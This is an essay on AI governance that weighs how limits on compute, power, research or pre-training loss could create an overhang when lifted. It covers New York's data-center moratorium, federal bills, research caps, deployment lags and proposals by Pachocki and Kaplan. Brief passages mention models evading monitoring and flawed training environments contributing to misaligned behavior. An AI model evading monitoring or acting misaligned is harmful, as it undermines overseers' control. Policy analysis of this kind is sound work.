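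Whether this is a good trade depends on when the dangerous capabilities appear and how much researchers can learn from weaker models. If Belrose is right that safety research needs the most capable models, nine months with the stronger models could be more useful than 15 with the weaker ones. But the example assumes that the developer makes up all the compute it missed. If it only resumes its old growth rate, researchers gain the additional 15 months and lose no time later.

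A limit also doesn't have to end all at once. Supporters of a pause generally want it to lead to lasting regulation, and some agree with Belrose that pausing and then removing every limit would make a rapid rise in capability more likely. Belrose replied that they can't assume lasting regulation will follow. A pause might also last until better algorithms alone had produced human-level AI, in which case there would be no sudden end to worry about.

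People sometimes use the overhang argument selectively, to justify building faster. If unused computing power is dangerous, building more chips should also be a concern, because more of them would be available when a future limit on training ended. AI companies' success has led to more chip production and new power plants. OpenAI warned about a compute overhang in 2023 and then increased its own computing power about fourfold a year. This isn't strictly inconsistent, since chips already in use are not an overhang. But anyone who opposes a limit because of overhang should show that the later jump would do more harm than the delay does good, and whether it would depends on the proposal.

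### Shortages end slowly and laws can end in a day

Horton describes a future in which American AI development slows without anyone deciding to slow it. Nobody could end such a slowdown on a particular day, because power would return one site at a time.

A legal limit can end suddenly if a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. How soon companies could then use more computing power depends on what the law restricted. If it stopped construction, they would still need a year or two to build, but if it stopped them from using finished data centers, or from using them for certain kinds of work, they could start the same day. Moratoria on data centers mostly limit construction, so they are less likely to end in a jump in capability than the speed of repeal suggests.

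New York has the first statewide moratorium. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which pauses state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. According to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the pause lasts until a state agency completes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

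The order has large gaps. It exempts projects whose applications were already complete and sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. It also doesn't affect local permits. The legislature had passed a stricter bill on June 4, with a one-year moratorium starting at 20 MW, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*, thought Hochul would probably veto that bill by the end of the year.

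New York's pause could in principle end with a rush of approvals. Trinity Consultants' *New York Pauses NYSDEC Permitting with First Moratorium for Large Data Centers* notes that the state is holding applications rather than rejecting them. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium* reports that data centers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW to the state's grid as of May 2026. That is about 40% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. But many such requests never become projects, and those that do will still need grid connections and buildings after they get permits. Developers can also build in other states during the pause. The pause is therefore unlikely to create much of an overhang at any large AI company.

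A national moratorium would be harder to avoid. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in March 2026 for data centers of more than 20 MW. Horton reports that they cited the safety of new AI models and the effects on workers as well as the environment. *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"*, by the campaign group Progressive Secretary, identifies the bills as S. 4214 and H.R. 9442 and presents them as a pause until people know more about data centers.

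The proposal has not become law. In July, Siegel and Portuondo reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) that a House committee was about to vote on data center energy legislation, but that a moratorium was not under consideration. Support has grown since. In November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to the Times Republican article *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026).

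If such a law passed and lasted several years, American developers would face something close to the power ceiling in the earlier examples, except for what they could build abroad. Repeal would let them start building everywhere at once, but the recovery would probably still take years because they would all be competing for the same transformers and turbines.

### Better algorithms weaken fixed limits

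Limits on power or compute also weaken while they are in effect. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer that stays under a fixed compute limit can train with nine times the effective compute after two years. A fixed limit on power weakens faster, because new chips also do about 40% more computing per watt each year.

| Fixed limit | Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute allowed after two years | After five years |
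|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.9× | 3.6× | 25× |
| Compute | 3× | 9× | 243× |
| Power | 1.9× | 7× | 130× |
| Power | 3× | 18× | 1,300× |

The 1.9-fold rows, which use the estimated rate for constant compute, are probably closer to what would happen under a strict limit.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a threshold on training compute as its example of a limit, partly because the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for risk. It lists algorithmic progress among the main difficulties in checking that countries comply. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. That threshold seemed well above existing models in 2023, but it would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

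The thresholds in the data center proposals could leave room for large training runs. By the earlier calculation for a 1 GW campus, a 20 MW site with about 6,800 Blackwell chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, more than half of what recent frontier models took to train. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers. This matters more for the federal proposal, which has safety as one of its stated aims, than for New York's order, which is about the grid and the environment.

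An obvious response is to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms become more efficient. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this for a ceiling on training compute in *Time* in 2023. If efficiency triples each year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years to hold effective compute steady.

Lowering the threshold creates an overhang that a fixed threshold avoids, because a fixed limit lets developers use most algorithmic gains as they arise and a falling limit doesn't. If a government repealed the falling limit after two years, developers could immediately return to runs of 10²⁶ FLOP and use nine times as much effective compute without adding any chips. The better a limit holds capability down, the more unused potential it leaves, unless it also slows research into better algorithms.

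### Limits on research

Several proposals from 2026 therefore restrict research. Larsen and Dean propose compute disclosures checked by independent auditors, and then a limit on the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They don't think a year is likely to be enough, and would use it to set up a more durable agreement.

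A cap on research compute has nearly the opposite effect to a power ceiling. Under a power ceiling, developers can protect their research by turning away customers. A research cap shifts compute to customers, so developers run fewer experiments to find better methods, and less potential for a sudden jump builds up in algorithms. But developers keep adding chips. If the cap rose overnight from 15% of compute back to 64%, research compute would more than quadruple, because the chips would already be installed and running.

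A rule could instead restrict which models developers use for AI research. A lag would allow only models above a certain age, and a freeze would bar models above a set level of capability. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find caps on research compute about as good as these restrictions or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two approaches, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag or freeze has more lasting benefits.

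Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a short lag. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it grows by about a third in six weeks, so this delay could leave only a small overhang.

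The AI Futures Project, which published Larsen and Dean's proposal, has also suggested a simpler first step. Its *How to pace the US frontier* begins with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for users. This would stop nearly all large experiments, so companies would accumulate few new methods. They would also be able to return every chip to research when the pause ended.

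### Limits on pre-training loss

A limit on what a model can do, unlike a limit on the resources used to build it, would not weaken as algorithms improve. This is the main attraction of Pachocki's November 2026 proposal. Developers would agree on common limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

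Companies would first have to make their loss figures comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token and would make Anthropic look closer to any limit. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, and another splits it into 350 tokens with an average loss of 0.50. The total loss is 175 for both, so they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment would be easy and that they were not making a specific proposal.

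Kaplan responded in December with objections that the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) summarizes in *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). He argued that because the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, a limit could stop the weaker of two models first. GPT-4.5, for example, had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, 12 points below o3. He also argued that companies could change their training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model less useful.

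Kaplan's last objection is that limiting only pre-training would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic's models practice on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds another problem from Anthropic's response, which is that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

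The prediction about reinforcement learning is convincing, because OpenAI did much the same when its pre-training stalled. The accumulation of better methods matters more for overhang. A loss limit would not restrict chips or experiments. If effective compute kept growing twelvefold a year, developers that waited a year at the limit could pre-train with twelve times as much effective compute once the limit was lifted, using chips they already had. They could also apply a year of improvements in reinforcement learning to the new models. After a power shortage, a developer would not have those chips or as many new methods, so a loss limit could end in a larger jump than a shortage of the same length.

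In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Stein-Perlman raises the same problem and would rather limit research, preferably with compute caps. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pre-training alone is not enough. Kaplan proposes tracking, alongside loss, the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Including overall capability would remove much of the incentive to switch to reinforcement learning, but it would not stop better methods from accumulating.

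### Lifting a limit in steps

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and later resume it from a worse position. Leicht is more sympathetic to "pacing", or choosing how fast development goes, but says no one knows what it would involve in practice. Pacing could mean gradually raising a limit that already exists.

A cap on research compute would be the easiest to raise this way, because auditors already check that number. If the cap rose by a fifth every three months, it would go from 15% to 64% of a company's compute in two years. A construction moratorium could end with a yearly quota of permits. If New York approved 3 GW a year, it would take four years to work through the 12 GW of requests. Even without a quota, construction times would spread out the new capacity.

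Regulators could let training runs grow in a few moderate steps, with a waiting period after each. Three steps of about 2.8-fold each would close a 23-fold gap in compute. If each training run lasted 100 days and developers then waited the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for a different purpose, this would take 16 to 19 months. Growth of that size normally takes about 15 months, so safety researchers would have slightly more time than if there had never been a limit. The actual steps would be somewhat larger because algorithms would keep improving between them.

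Regulators also have to choose whether a limit ends on a fixed date or when a condition is met. A fixed date helps companies plan, but it also lets them have buildings and chips ready for that day, which makes a jump more likely. A condition, such as New York's environmental study or Pachocki's monitoring milestone, is harder to prepare for but also harder to judge. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. A government under pressure from industry might declare a vague condition met, or its opponents might never accept that it had been.

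A permanent waiting period avoids the question of when to lift the limit. If developers have to wait 90 days before using each new model for research, progress continues with a delay, and they have no end date to prepare for. Even if a government abolished the rule, researchers would only gain access to models up to three months newer.

Any gradual schedule depends on competitors keeping to it too. Stein-Perlman worries that China could steal the methods American labs had built up under a limit, and that the labs would then probably abandon the limit immediately. In that case, both countries would jump in capability at the same time, with little reason to wait between steps.
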